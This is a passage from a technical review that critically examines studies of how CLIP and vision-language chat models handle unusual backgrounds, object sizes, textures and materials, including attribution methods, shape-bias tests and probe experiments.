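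The average drop in accuracy gives equal weight to natural settings, such as a zebra on the savanna, and absurd ones, such as a submarine in a living room. The paper does not report accuracy for each pair of class and background, so readers can't compare the drop in natural settings with the drop in odd ones.

The paper describes no protection for the object other than the instruction to Emu2, whereas ObjectCompose used a mask. In a supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, published in June 2026, 41 people rated how well the main object had survived the editing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.86. If everyone gave whole numbers, between 3.5% and 14% of the ratings were below 5, so badly damaged objects were probably rare. The supplement does not report how many images the participants rated or how the researchers chose those images. The researchers also did not ask participants to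 name the objects, so there is no human accuracy to compare with CLIP's.

COVAR also lacks a control in which the editor redraws the original scene. In ObjectCompose, CLIP lost about six points even when the new backgrounds followed a caption of the original photograph, so some of the drop in COVAR may also come from the editing.

### Large differences between classes

CLIP ViT-B/16 had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet class names. Its accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The water ouzel is a bird that lives by streams, and in one of the paper's examples CLIP recognises it mainly from the surrounding water.

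The reported drops may be percentages of the original accuracy rather than percentage points, which would make them smaller than they look. The supplement calls one of the class results a "relative" drop. ViT-B/16 scores 52.2% on the new backgrounds. If its drop of 23.78 is in percentage points, it scored about 76% on the original photographs, a figure that the paper does not print. If the drop is relative, it scored 68.5% and lost about 16 points. The 68.5% figure is close to the model's accuracy on all of ImageNet, but the 33 classes may be easier than average, so the match does not show which reading is correct.

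Other models show a broadly similar pattern across classes, with exceptions such as barn spiders, where the drop is about 20 for ViT-B/16 and 80 for ViT-B/32.

The researchers list the classes that CLIP predicts most often on eight of the backgrounds. These include "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car" on railway tracks, "bullfrog" in swamps, and "Arabian camel" in deserts. They take this as a sign that the background often influences the answer more than the object does. But all of the 16 listed classes except bullet train and freight car are among COVAR's own 33, if "locomotive" means the electric locomotive. Each desert set includes 50 images of camels, so "Arabian camel" would be a frequent answer even if CLIP made no mistakes. A count of how often CLIP called other objects camels would be better evidence.

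Real photographs of objects in varied settings seem easier for CLIP to classify. In the supplement, CLIP gets 88.36% accuracy on NICO, a collection of such photographs, with large drops in only a few cases. One is cars in water, which CLIP tends to classify as ships and gets right only around 30% of the time. NICO is also easier because it has far fewer classes than ImageNet.

### Tracing an answer to part of the image

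An accuracy drop does not show which part of a picture led to the wrong name. Agarwal and colleagues therefore developed an attribution method called Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), which needs no training. For ViT-B/16 it works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a vector for each of the image's 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It also computes a summary vector, which gathers information from the patches through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each patch contributes.
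2. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts the patch vectors into seven groups of similar vectors. In a picture of a spider on a beach, one group might cover the spider and another the sand.
3. CCI takes one group and sets the attention scores of its patches to minus infinity. Their weights become zero, so the summary vector gets nothing from them.
4. CCI compares the new summary vector with the caption and records how far the similarity has fallen. It repeats this for each group.
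5. Each group's share of the total fall becomes its importance, and a heatmap displays these shares over the image.

If **v** is the original image vector, **v**ₖ the vector with group *k* blocked, and **t** the caption vector, the fall in similarity and the importance of the group are

$$\Delta s_k = \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}) - \cos(\mathbf{v}_k, \mathbf{t}), \qquad w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} \Delta s_j}$$

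In one COVAR image, CLIP classifies a barn spider on a beach as a crab. Suppose the image's similarity to the crab caption is 0.30, and that blocking the sand lowers it to 0.24, blocking the spider lowers it to 0.28, and blocking the other groups makes no difference. The drops are 0.06 and 0.02, so the sand gets 75% of the importance and the spider gets 25%.

The formula can give negative shares and shares above 100% if blocking a group raises the similarity. If blocking the sky raised it from 0.30 to 0.34, the total fall would be only 0.04, and the three shares would be 150%, 50% and −100%. The paper does not explain how CCI handles such cases.

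To test the heatmaps, the researchers replaced the most important pixels with noise in 100 steps and tracked CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 for CCI and 0.25 for Grad-ECLIP, the best earlier method. A lower figure is better because it means accuracy fell sooner. Changing the number of groups from three to ten made little difference.

This supports CCI's ranking of regions within an image, but it does not show that CCI divides the credit correctly between object and background. Attribution methods can differ widely on that split. On Waterbirds pictures that CLIP misclassified, CCI assigned an average of 16% of the credit to the background, while an older method, TextSpan, assigned 4%. Agarwal and colleagues count the higher figure in CCI's favour, although no one knows the correct figure.

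The layers where CCI blocks attention also matter. The main paper describes blocking it at every layer of the encoder, but the supplement describes blocking it only at the last. By then the patches have exchanged information many times, so a patch of sky may carry information about the bird in front of it. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found patch vectors in a base-sized CLIP-style model that encode the image as a whole and hold little information about their own location. These vectors are unusually long and, according to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), tend to appear in areas with little detail, such as a uniform background.

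Blocking such patches at the last layer would remove evidence about the object, and CCI would count that evidence as coming from the background. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) instead interprets the long vectors as carrying mainly background and texture information. If that is right, this error is smaller.

### Sorting the errors

For each error, a segmentation model called GroundedSAM marks the foreground, and CCI makes a heatmap for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted. The error counts as background-driven if the heatmap lies mainly outside the foreground, and otherwise as foreground-driven. GroundedSAM's masks have an average overlap of 93% with existing annotations on 12,419 ImageNet photographs.

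The foreground includes any other prominent object. When CLIP labels a photograph of a polar bear "bucket" because it contains a bucket, the error is foreground-driven. It would be background-driven if the background were defined as everything outside the labelled object, here the bear.

For each foreground-driven error, the researchers then give GPT-4o the true and predicted class names, without the picture, and ask whether the two classes look alike. Chimpanzee and siamang, a species of gibbon, are similar, but cat and airplane are not.

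*Concept Regions Matter* presents the rate of background-driven errors as a share of all errors. A workshop version of the paper defines the rate of confusion between similar classes as a share of foreground-driven errors only. For ViT-B/16 on the new backgrounds, the published rates are 15.6% for background-driven errors and 43.7% for confusion between similar classes. The model misclassifies 47.8% of the images, so the rates work out as follows.

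| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Background-driven | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Foreground-driven, similar class | 36.9% | 17.6% |
| Foreground-driven, dissimilar class | 47.5% | 22.7% |

The paper calls confusion between similar classes the dominant source of error. Such confusion is more common than background-driven errors, but by the workshop definition the remaining errors, between classes that do not look alike, are even more common. If both published rates are instead shares of all errors, confusion between similar classes is only slightly more common than the remaining errors, at 43.7% versus 40.7%. The paper suggests distracting objects as one cause of the remaining errors but does not count them.

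### Background-driven errors on CounterAnimal and COVAR

Background-driven errors make up 6.7% of ViT-B/16's errors on CounterAnimal, 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 15.6% on COVAR's new backgrounds. ImageNet is the better baseline for COVAR because many of CounterAnimal's animals resemble each other and nearly all fill most of the frame.

On CounterAnimal itself, background-driven errors make up nearly the same share of CLIP's errors in both groups, 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard one. CLIP misclassifies 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. They account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the gap is a poor measure of how much CLIP relies on the background.

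According to CCI, the background accounts for about a tenth of the gap for ViT-B/16, whereas the masking test by Rubinstein and colleagues removed about two-fifths of the gap for ViT-L/14.

The difference in models may explain some of this, but the two methods also measure different things. Masking shows how many errors go away without the background, whereas CCI shows where most of the evidence for the wrong name lies. In one example, CLIP calls a jaguar a cheetah, and the heatmap falls on the animal. The spots may support both names about equally, so that the grass around the jaguar determines which one CLIP picks. CCI would still count the error as foreground-driven, even if a different background would have corrected it.

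COVAR's results also suggest that CCI misses much of the background's influence. If ImageNet's rate of 9.1% also holds for COVAR's 33 classes, background-driven errors rose from about 2% of the original photographs to 7.5% of the edited ones. Errors of all kinds rose by about 24 points. CCI therefore counts less than a quarter of the extra errors as background-driven, although the researchers meant to change only the background. If accuracy really fell by 16 points, the fraction is still below a third.

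Damage from editing could explain some of the other errors, but the loss of a helpful background is a more likely cause. Without a stream behind it, a water ouzel looks like several other small dark birds. When CLIP picks one of those, the heatmap falls on the bird, so the error counts as foreground-driven even though the model had relied on the background. The 15.6% is best read as the share of errors in which the new scene itself suggested the wrong class.

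### Larger models and different training data

COVAR includes models that share an architecture or a training set, so some comparisons are fairly clean. The table shows six of these models, all with 224-pixel input. The ImageNet scores come from *Benchmark Results* by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and distributes CLIP-style models. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by its background-driven share. All figures are percentages.

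| Model | Training data | ImageNet | New backgrounds | Background-driven, of errors | Background-driven, of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.3 | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 78.0 | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 80.1 | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 75.5 | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 81.4 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 6.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 79.2 | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |

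The first three models differ mainly in size. Going from ViT-L to the much larger ViT-bigG adds 4.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.9 on the new backgrounds, and the share of images with background-driven errors does not change. Going from a base model to a large one helps more. With DataComp-1B data, ViT-B/16 gets 55.7% on COVAR and ViT-L/14 gets 62.2%, a gain of 6.5 points, compared with 5.7 on ImageNet.

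Model size appears to help more on CounterAnimal, where Wang and colleagues found gaps of 16.0, 12.6 and 10.6 points for the same three LAION-2B models. But much of that gap has causes other than the background, and the larger models may handle those better.

Changing the training data while keeping ViT-L/14 makes a bigger difference, with a gap of 5.7 points between the models trained on OpenAI's data and on DataComp-1B. The OpenAI and LAION-2B models are level on ImageNet but differ by 3.2 points on COVAR, so ImageNet accuracy does not fully predict accuracy on new backgrounds. The models also differ in length of training, but the DataComp-1B model did better than the LAION-2B model after training on fewer samples, about 13 billion compared with 32 billion, counting repeats.

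The DFN-2B model is an anomaly because it has the highest ImageNet score of the six but a lower COVAR score than the same architecture trained on LAION-2B. On CounterAnimal's hard group, the DFN-2B version beats the LAION-2B version by 14 points. A loading error may explain the low COVAR score. OpenCLIP lists the DFN-2B model under a name ending in "quickgelu", a variant of a function applied inside the network. The COVAR table includes this label for the larger DFN model but omits it for this one. If the researchers loaded the model with the standard function, its accuracy would be too low.

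Higher input resolution raises scores slightly. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rises from 56.5% to 57.6% when the input goes from 224 to 336 pixels, and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B rises from 63.2% to 65.2% at 378 pixels, the highest score of all 18 models. A base-sized SigLIP 2 model with 384-pixel input scores 64.1%, beating ViT-bigG. The two models differ in data, training method and resolution, so it is unclear which of these matters, but model size is not the main limit.

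### The case for curated data

DataComp-1B and DFN-2B consist of web images filtered for quality. Agarwal and colleagues claim that models trained on such curated data rely less on the background, and cite DataComp-1B as an example, but their table gives the claim little support.

Among the ViT-L/14 models, background-driven errors make up a slightly smaller share of errors for both curated sets (15.7%) than for LAION-2B (16.9%) or OpenAI's data (17.1%). The share for DataComp-1B is also slightly lower than for OpenAI's data with ViT-B/16 (14.2% against 15.6%), but much higher with ViT-B/32 (23.6% against 14.0%). The DataComp version of ViT-B/32 makes fewer errors overall than OpenAI's, but its background-driven errors are more common even as a share of all images (10.4% against 7.3%). It also takes slightly larger images, 256 pixels wide instead of 224, which would not be expected to make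 it worse.

CounterAnimal provides better evidence for the claim. Wang and colleagues found that ViT-L/14 has a gap of 15 to 16 points when trained on OpenAI's data or LAION-2B, and 9 to 10 points when trained on DataComp-1B or DFN-2B. The gap alone does not show that the background is responsible. But when Rubinstein and colleagues masked the backgrounds, the gap narrowed for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and hardly changed for a model trained on DataComp. This is the expected result if the DataComp model relied less on the background.

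The claim that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background has a similar weakness. It holds for SigLIP 2 and the base-sized models trained on DataComp-1B. But among the models trained on OpenAI's data, ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, has a lower background-driven share than ViT-B/16 on the new backgrounds and in six of the seven other image sets, where the researchers also changed the object's size, angle or position.

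The SigLIP 2 models have both high accuracy and high background-driven shares, from 19.8% to 36.0%. These shares may not be comparable with CLIP's, because SigLIP models combine their patches in a separate attention layer instead of using a summary vector throughout the encoder. The paper does not explain how the researchers adapted CCI to this design.

### Smaller objects

Each of the 33,000 images also has 11 altered versions, which brings COVAR to 396,000 images. Four of the versions show the object at smaller sizes, and two show it from new viewpoints. The other five are a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a shift, a crop and a rotation. The table shows the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 in percentages.

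| Change added to the new background | Accuracy | Background-driven, of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 15.6 |
| Crop to the centre | 54.8 | 13.1 |
| Left–right flip | 52.3 | 13.8 |
| Shift | 51.7 | 14.0 |
| Rotation by up to 45° | 42.6 | 16.0 |
| Top–bottom flip | 35.2 | 14.2 |
| New viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| Smaller object | 25.0 | 33.9 |

Shrinking the object lowers accuracy more than changing the background. ViT-B/16 loses about 31% of its correct answers when the background changes. Then shrinking the object lowers its accuracy by another 27 points, or 52% of the answers it still had right. The best model on COVAR falls from 65.2% to 39.3%. Even for zebras, where the other changes lower accuracy by about 5% on average, shrinking the animal lowers it by almost 30%.

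The new viewpoints are nearly as damaging, but the background-driven share barely changes. Those images come from Zero123++, a model that generates views of an object from other angles. The researchers report no check that the object stayed recognisable in them, and the human ratings covered only the images edited with Emu2.

When objects are smaller, the share of background-driven errors roughly doubles for most models. For ViT-B/16, these errors rise from 7.5% of the images to about 25%. In one example, CLIP recognises an African elephant on a railway track at its original size but calls it a freight car when it is small. The paper states that confusion between similar classes is still the main source of error in every set of images, but in its table for smaller objects, background-driven errors are more common than such confusion in 14 of the 18 models.

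Some of the accuracy loss is probably due to lost detail. To shrink an object, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to extend the scene around it to as much as eight times the original size. If that means eight times the width, an object 160 pixels wide shrinks to 20 pixels, little more than one patch, and a person might also struggle to tell an alligator lizard from other lizards at that size. The paper does not give accuracy at each size. The generated scenery is less likely to be the problem, because Stable Diffusion also filled the borders of the shifted images and accuracy on those hardly changed. However, it had to generate far more of the picture when extending the scene.

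CCI may also exaggerate the rise in background-driven errors. It divides 196 patches into seven groups, an average of 28 each, so an object that covers only one or two patches will usually be grouped with many more background patches. The heatmap would then lie mainly outside the object even if the object alone caused CLIP's error. Running CCI on the small objects that CLIP named correctly would show how often this happens, but the paper reports the split only for errors.

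Unedited photographs also provide evidence that object size affects accuracy, without relying on CCI. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) used an object detector to find the object in ImageNet photographs and cropped each picture around it before CLIP classified it. The gain over ordinary CLIP was largest for small objects with each of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Cropping also removes background, as in OCCAM, which may explain part of the gain.

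## Texture and material in chat models

On ImageNet-D, unusual textures and materials gave most chat models more trouble than unusual backgrounds, but that test was built around CLIP's mistakes. Chat models do better on other tests. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, most chat models name the shape more often. They still make mistakes, such as describing a plastic wing nut as a chocolate. The newest open models come close to people at matching materials, but there appears to be no published test of whether the leading closed models of 2026 can name objects made of unusual materials.

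### Cue-conflict images

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make images such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed 1,200 of these cue-conflict images to chat models from 2023 and early 2024. The models had to pick the option that best described the image from a list of 16 classes, which always included both the shape's class and the texture's class. The measure is called shape bias:

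$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

For example, the published percentages imply that the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 gave 617 shape answers and 346 texture answers. Its shape bias is therefore 617/(617 + 346), or 64.1%. The other 237 answers named neither class and don't count toward the shape bias.

The table shows some of the results in percentages. The last column is the product of the other two.

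| Model | Shape bias | Answers naming either class | Answers naming the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22.3 | 67.3 | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 59.8 | 83.8 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4V | 47.9 | 69.8 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0 | 73.8 | 41.3 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.2+ | 61.1 | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4 | 85.5 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1 | 82.3 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 64.1 | 80.3 | 51.4 |
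| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3 | 89.3 | 61.0 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna 7B | 73.8 | 72.3 | 53.3 |

People have a shape bias of 96%, far above any of the chat models. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI chat model, is the only one in the table that named the texture more often than the shape. It also refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. These refusals lower its accuracy but are not counted in its shape bias.

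The list of options does not explain the preference for shape. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models for a short description instead and matched it to the closest of the 16 class names, the average shape bias was 63.9%, compared with 61.6% for multiple choice. However, almost a third of the descriptions mentioned none of the 16 classes, so the matching was partly guesswork.

Most of the preference for shape in chat models seems to come from the image encoder, with the language model shifting it by a few points either way. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven chat models with their own encoders. Five had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the largest was a fall of 9.5 points for Emu2-Chat. The chat models were also less accurate than their encoders. The researchers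 stress that most chat models have a higher shape bias than CLIP ViT-L/14, and they suggest that adding a language model changes how the system uses visual information. The comparison with the models' own encoders gives this less support.

The language model seems to settle on one cue. In three chat models whose probabilities were accessible, nearly all the probability went to a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape's class and the texture's class were the two most likely options in only 17.7% of images. When this model names the shape, the texture's class is usually not the second most likely option.

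### Steering the answer with a prompt

If a chat model can use either shape or texture, the wording of the question might determine which one it uses. Gavrikov and colleagues first asked models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image. They then had another language model write new prompts, gave it each prompt's shape bias and accuracy, and let it try again.

The prompts could lower InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias from its usual 68.3% to 49%, but raise it only to 72%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The search for prompts used the same images as the final test, so the prompts may not work equally well on new images.

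People respond similarly. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%. A person who follows that instruction still sees the shape but answers a different question, and the same may be true of a chat model.

Changing the image had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. Adding noise, which hides fine patterns, raised InternVL's shape bias to 91.7%, and shuffling small patches of the image lowered it to 6.1%. Both changes reduced accuracy. These results are discouraging for someone who wants a chat model to recognise a knitted backpack, because asking the model for the shape changes its behaviour only slightly.

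### Why a preference for shape is not recognition

A model can have a high shape bias and still be poor at recognising shapes. InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias in the table, but InternVL-Chat 1.2+, whose shape bias is almost 13 points lower, named the shape in more images (55.5% against 53.3%). *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

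Cue-conflict images also pose a different problem from objects in odd materials. The clock texture on the airplane belongs to another class on the list, so it suggests a specific wrong answer. "Glass" is not an object, so a glass backpack suggests no such answer, and the model has to recognise the backpack without its usual cloth, seams and colours. Even a model that relied only on shape could still mistake a freckled spatula for a measuring cup, as CLIP did on ImageNet-D, if it identified the shape poorly.

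The score also depends on details of the test unrelated to shape. Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, so the texture fills more of the image than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture, without changing the shapes, raised models' shape bias.

Shape bias also depends on the list of possible answers. For networks trained on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues report average accuracies of 4% for shape and 21% for texture when the network can answer with any ImageNet class, and 20% and 30% when it can choose only from the preselected classes. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one. The chat models had only 16 options, so their shape bias might also change if they could name anything.

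People do not always recognise the textures either. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the shape or the texture in such images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the participants reached 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People may prefer shape partly because the textures are hard to make out. The original experiment could also have increased this preference, because its participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class.

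To replace the cue-conflict images, Kim and colleagues built a test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has 6,000 images of 20 classes, half of them easy to recognise by shape, such as an hourglass, and half by texture, such as brain coral. A model scores 1 if it ranks the right class first among all the classes, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Three CLIP-style models from OpenCLIP, each with a classifier trained on its image vectors, showed a clear bias towards shape on this test, but only one did on the cue-conflict images. This makes it more credible that CLIP-style encoders use shape. However, the new test does not measure how they handle a familiar shape with the wrong surface, because every picture shows a typical shape or a typical texture.

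### Do image classifiers rely on texture at all?

The 2019 cue-conflict experiment led to the widely repeated claim that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, arguing that a network may follow the texture in a conflicting image because the texture is more conspicuous than the shape, not because the network needs texture to recognise ordinary objects.

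They therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories. They smoothed away fine patterns with a filter that keeps edges, removed colour by converting the pictures to grey, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid leaves large parts of the object intact, while a 6 × 6 grid breaks up those parts as well. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that the models and 20 human participants kept.

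| | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture but almost three-quarters when the object's small parts were scrambled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. Of the twelve models tested, CLIP was the closest to people.

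This result doesn't necessarily conflict with CLIP's failures on odd textures, because a model could cope well with the loss of texture and still be misled by a wrong one. Smoothing a photograph of a backpack removes some of the evidence for "backpack" without adding evidence for anything else, whereas a knitted backpack has the patterns of a sweater. The photographs were also easy, since most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and the filter removed only about half of the fine detail by the researchers' measure.

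CLIP's good result could come from its training on captions, its architecture or its much larger training set. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested the effect of language more directly by adding it to small classifiers trained on labelled images. In their explicit method, a language model that stays fixed converts a description of each class into a vector. An extra term in the training loss then penalises the classifier when the similarities between its image vectors differ from those between the descriptions:

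$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N^2}\lVert S_{\text{image}} - S_{\text{text}}\rVert^2$$

Here *N* is the number of images in a batch, each *S* is a table of similarities between all pairs in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the descriptions of two kinds of dog are similar, the classifier learns to give their photographs similar vectors, even if their coats look different. The implicit method instead passes the image vectors through a fixed block taken from a language model.

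Both methods made the classifiers more accurate on images repainted with other textures, and both made them classify cue-conflict images more often by shape and less often by texture. The explicit method also raised accuracy on the unaltered images from 58.7% to 65.6%, while the implicit method raised it by only 1.3 points, so part of the explicit method's advantage on repainted images may come from a better classifier overall.

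Training on captions can reduce a model's use of texture, but how much depends on the network and on any later training. Gavrikov and colleagues found a shape bias of 20.8% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, slightly below the 22.3% of an ordinary ResNet-50. The CLIP models with a high shape bias all use vision transformers, but the architecture alone is not enough, because fine-tuning CLIP ViT-L/14-336 on ImageNet labels reduced its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%.

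### Real tools and 3D-printed tools

*Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2025) used physical objects instead of the software-altered images in the tests so far. A camera on a robot arm photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above. A segmentation model cut out each object, and eight open chat models described it in a few words.

A physical test avoids the errors an image generator can introduce. With a printed hammer, the experimenter knows the shape and material, and the photograph contains no traces of editing.

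The main measure, CIDEr, compares the words in a description with those in one written by a person, giving more weight to distinctive words. The exact description "metal tweezers" scored 5.00. ROUGE also counts matching words but gives no extra weight to distinctive ones.

| Chat model | CIDEr, real | CIDEr, printed | ROUGE, real | ROUGE, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2 (2.2B) | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
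| BLIP-2 (2.7B) | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3n (4B) | 1.24 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (32B) | 1.43 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA 1.6 (34B) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

CIDEr scores fell for all eight models. Qwen 2.5 VL, the best on real tools, lost more than half of its score. The mistakes could be serious for a robot. For example, Mistral Small described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and LLaVA 1.6 described a black plastic bolt as a firearm.

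The experiment is too small to show how much of the loss the plastic caused. Each set has ten objects and scores vary widely between them, so only BLIP-2's drop is clearly larger than chance would produce. ROUGE rose for four of the eight models. Models also gain points on both measures for describing colour and material, so a model can lose points for leaving out "plastic" even if it names the tool correctly.

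The two sets also have only three objects in common: the adjustable wrench, the hammer and the screwdriver. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts and bolts, which have no metal counterparts in the other set. The "chocolate" and "firearm" answers were both given for objects in this group. A small dark bolt seen from above might confuse the same models even if it were made of steel. Printing a copy of every real tool and photographing each pair from the same position would settle whether the material is responsible, particularly if the score counted only whether the model named the tool.

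CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare the description directly with the image, hardly changed between the two sets. Tavella and colleagues consider it unsuitable for this purpose. If CLIP mistakes a brown plastic object for chocolate, it will give a good score to a chat model that makes the same mistake. This is a reason for caution about any test of unusual materials that uses CLIP to grade the answers.

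### Where a chat model loses the object

A wrong answer could mean that the encoder never captured the object or that a later stage failed to use the information. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for the point of failure. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the vectors at one stage of a model while the model stays fixed. If the probe classifies the object correctly, the information is present at that stage.

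They placed probes after the encoder, after the connector (which they call the projection layer) and at the output of the language model, and compared them with the written answer. The table shows percentage accuracy for LLaVA-NeXT on photographs of everyday scenes.

| Picture | Encoder | Connector | Language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5 | 74.5 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Object on a plain background | 88.3 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
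| Object replaced by a silhouette | 63.7 | 59.7 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| Edges only | 62.0 | 60.1 | 53.1 | 52.4 |
| Shuffled patches | 73.5 | 70.1 | 65.1 | 65.2 |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs after the connector. On the original photographs, accuracy falls by three points between the encoder and the connector, and by another seven between the connector and the written answer. Removing the background raises accuracy by 11 points at the encoder but by only five in the written answer, so the chat model loses more than half of the gain.

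The silhouettes are the closest test of surface appearance, because they remove the object's texture and colour but keep its outline and surroundings. They lower the encoder's accuracy by 14 points and the written answer's by 26. Removing an object's normal surface therefore causes a problem for the encoder and a larger one for the language model. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' results on ImageNet-D, where SigLIP alone did better than every chat model built on it.

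The loss is far greater for classes that look alike. On photographs of dog breeds, a probe on LLaVA-NeXT's encoder scores 90.4%, while the model's written answers score 31.0%. Using a language model with 34 billion parameters instead of seven billion raises the latter score to 49.4%. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training data, since only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune a similar model were about dog breeds. If that is right, fine-tuning on examples of objects in unusual materials might help chat models even without a better encoder.

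Probes can exaggerate what a model has lost, because each probe is trained on labelled examples of the exact task, while the chat model answers without such training. This can't explain the whole gap, since the probe at the language model's output was trained the same way and did little better than the written answer. But that probe averaged all the output vectors, which may have blurred information that the model could still have used.

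Chandhok and colleagues also conclude that chat models rely on texture more than shape, because keeping only the edges lowered accuracy more than shuffling patches did. This evidence is weak because an edge map removes colour, shading and background along with texture, and the damage from shuffling depends on patch size, as Burgert and colleagues showed. The result also doesn't contradict the shape bias that Gavrikov and colleagues found, since a model can follow shape when shape and texture disagree and still do badly when it sees only edges.

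### Newer chat models

Two studies tested newer chat models on shape, texture and material without asking them to name anything. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025), each image has four panels, and the model has to choose which of the other three shows the same shape as the first. The shapes are irregular outlines taken from photographs, and most of the outlines do not resemble any particular object. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the shapes were not rotated. Guessing would score 33%.

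| Model | Plain colours | Black shape, textured background | Shape and background both textured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 99 | 91 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95 | 81 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 | 90 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92 | 86 | 68 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 95 | 74 | 67 |
| CLIP descriptor, no chat model | 98 | 83 | 48 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the background already has a texture, filling the shape with one too lowers the chat models' accuracy by another 7 to 18 points and CLIP's by 35. A textured shape on a textured background is harder to see, but people made no mistakes, so the images still contained enough information to identify the shape. This is the clearest evidence that a change of surface alone can stop a chat model from recognising a shape.

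Familiar shapes are easier to match. With both textures changed and the shapes also rotated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 79% of outlines of things such as cars and cats, but only 63% of irregular outlines. Eppel and colleagues think the models match shapes by describing them in words, such as "ragged" or "like a bird", and that a new texture changes the description. In support of this, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well (80% against 78%) when it described each shape separately and a second model chose using only the descriptions.

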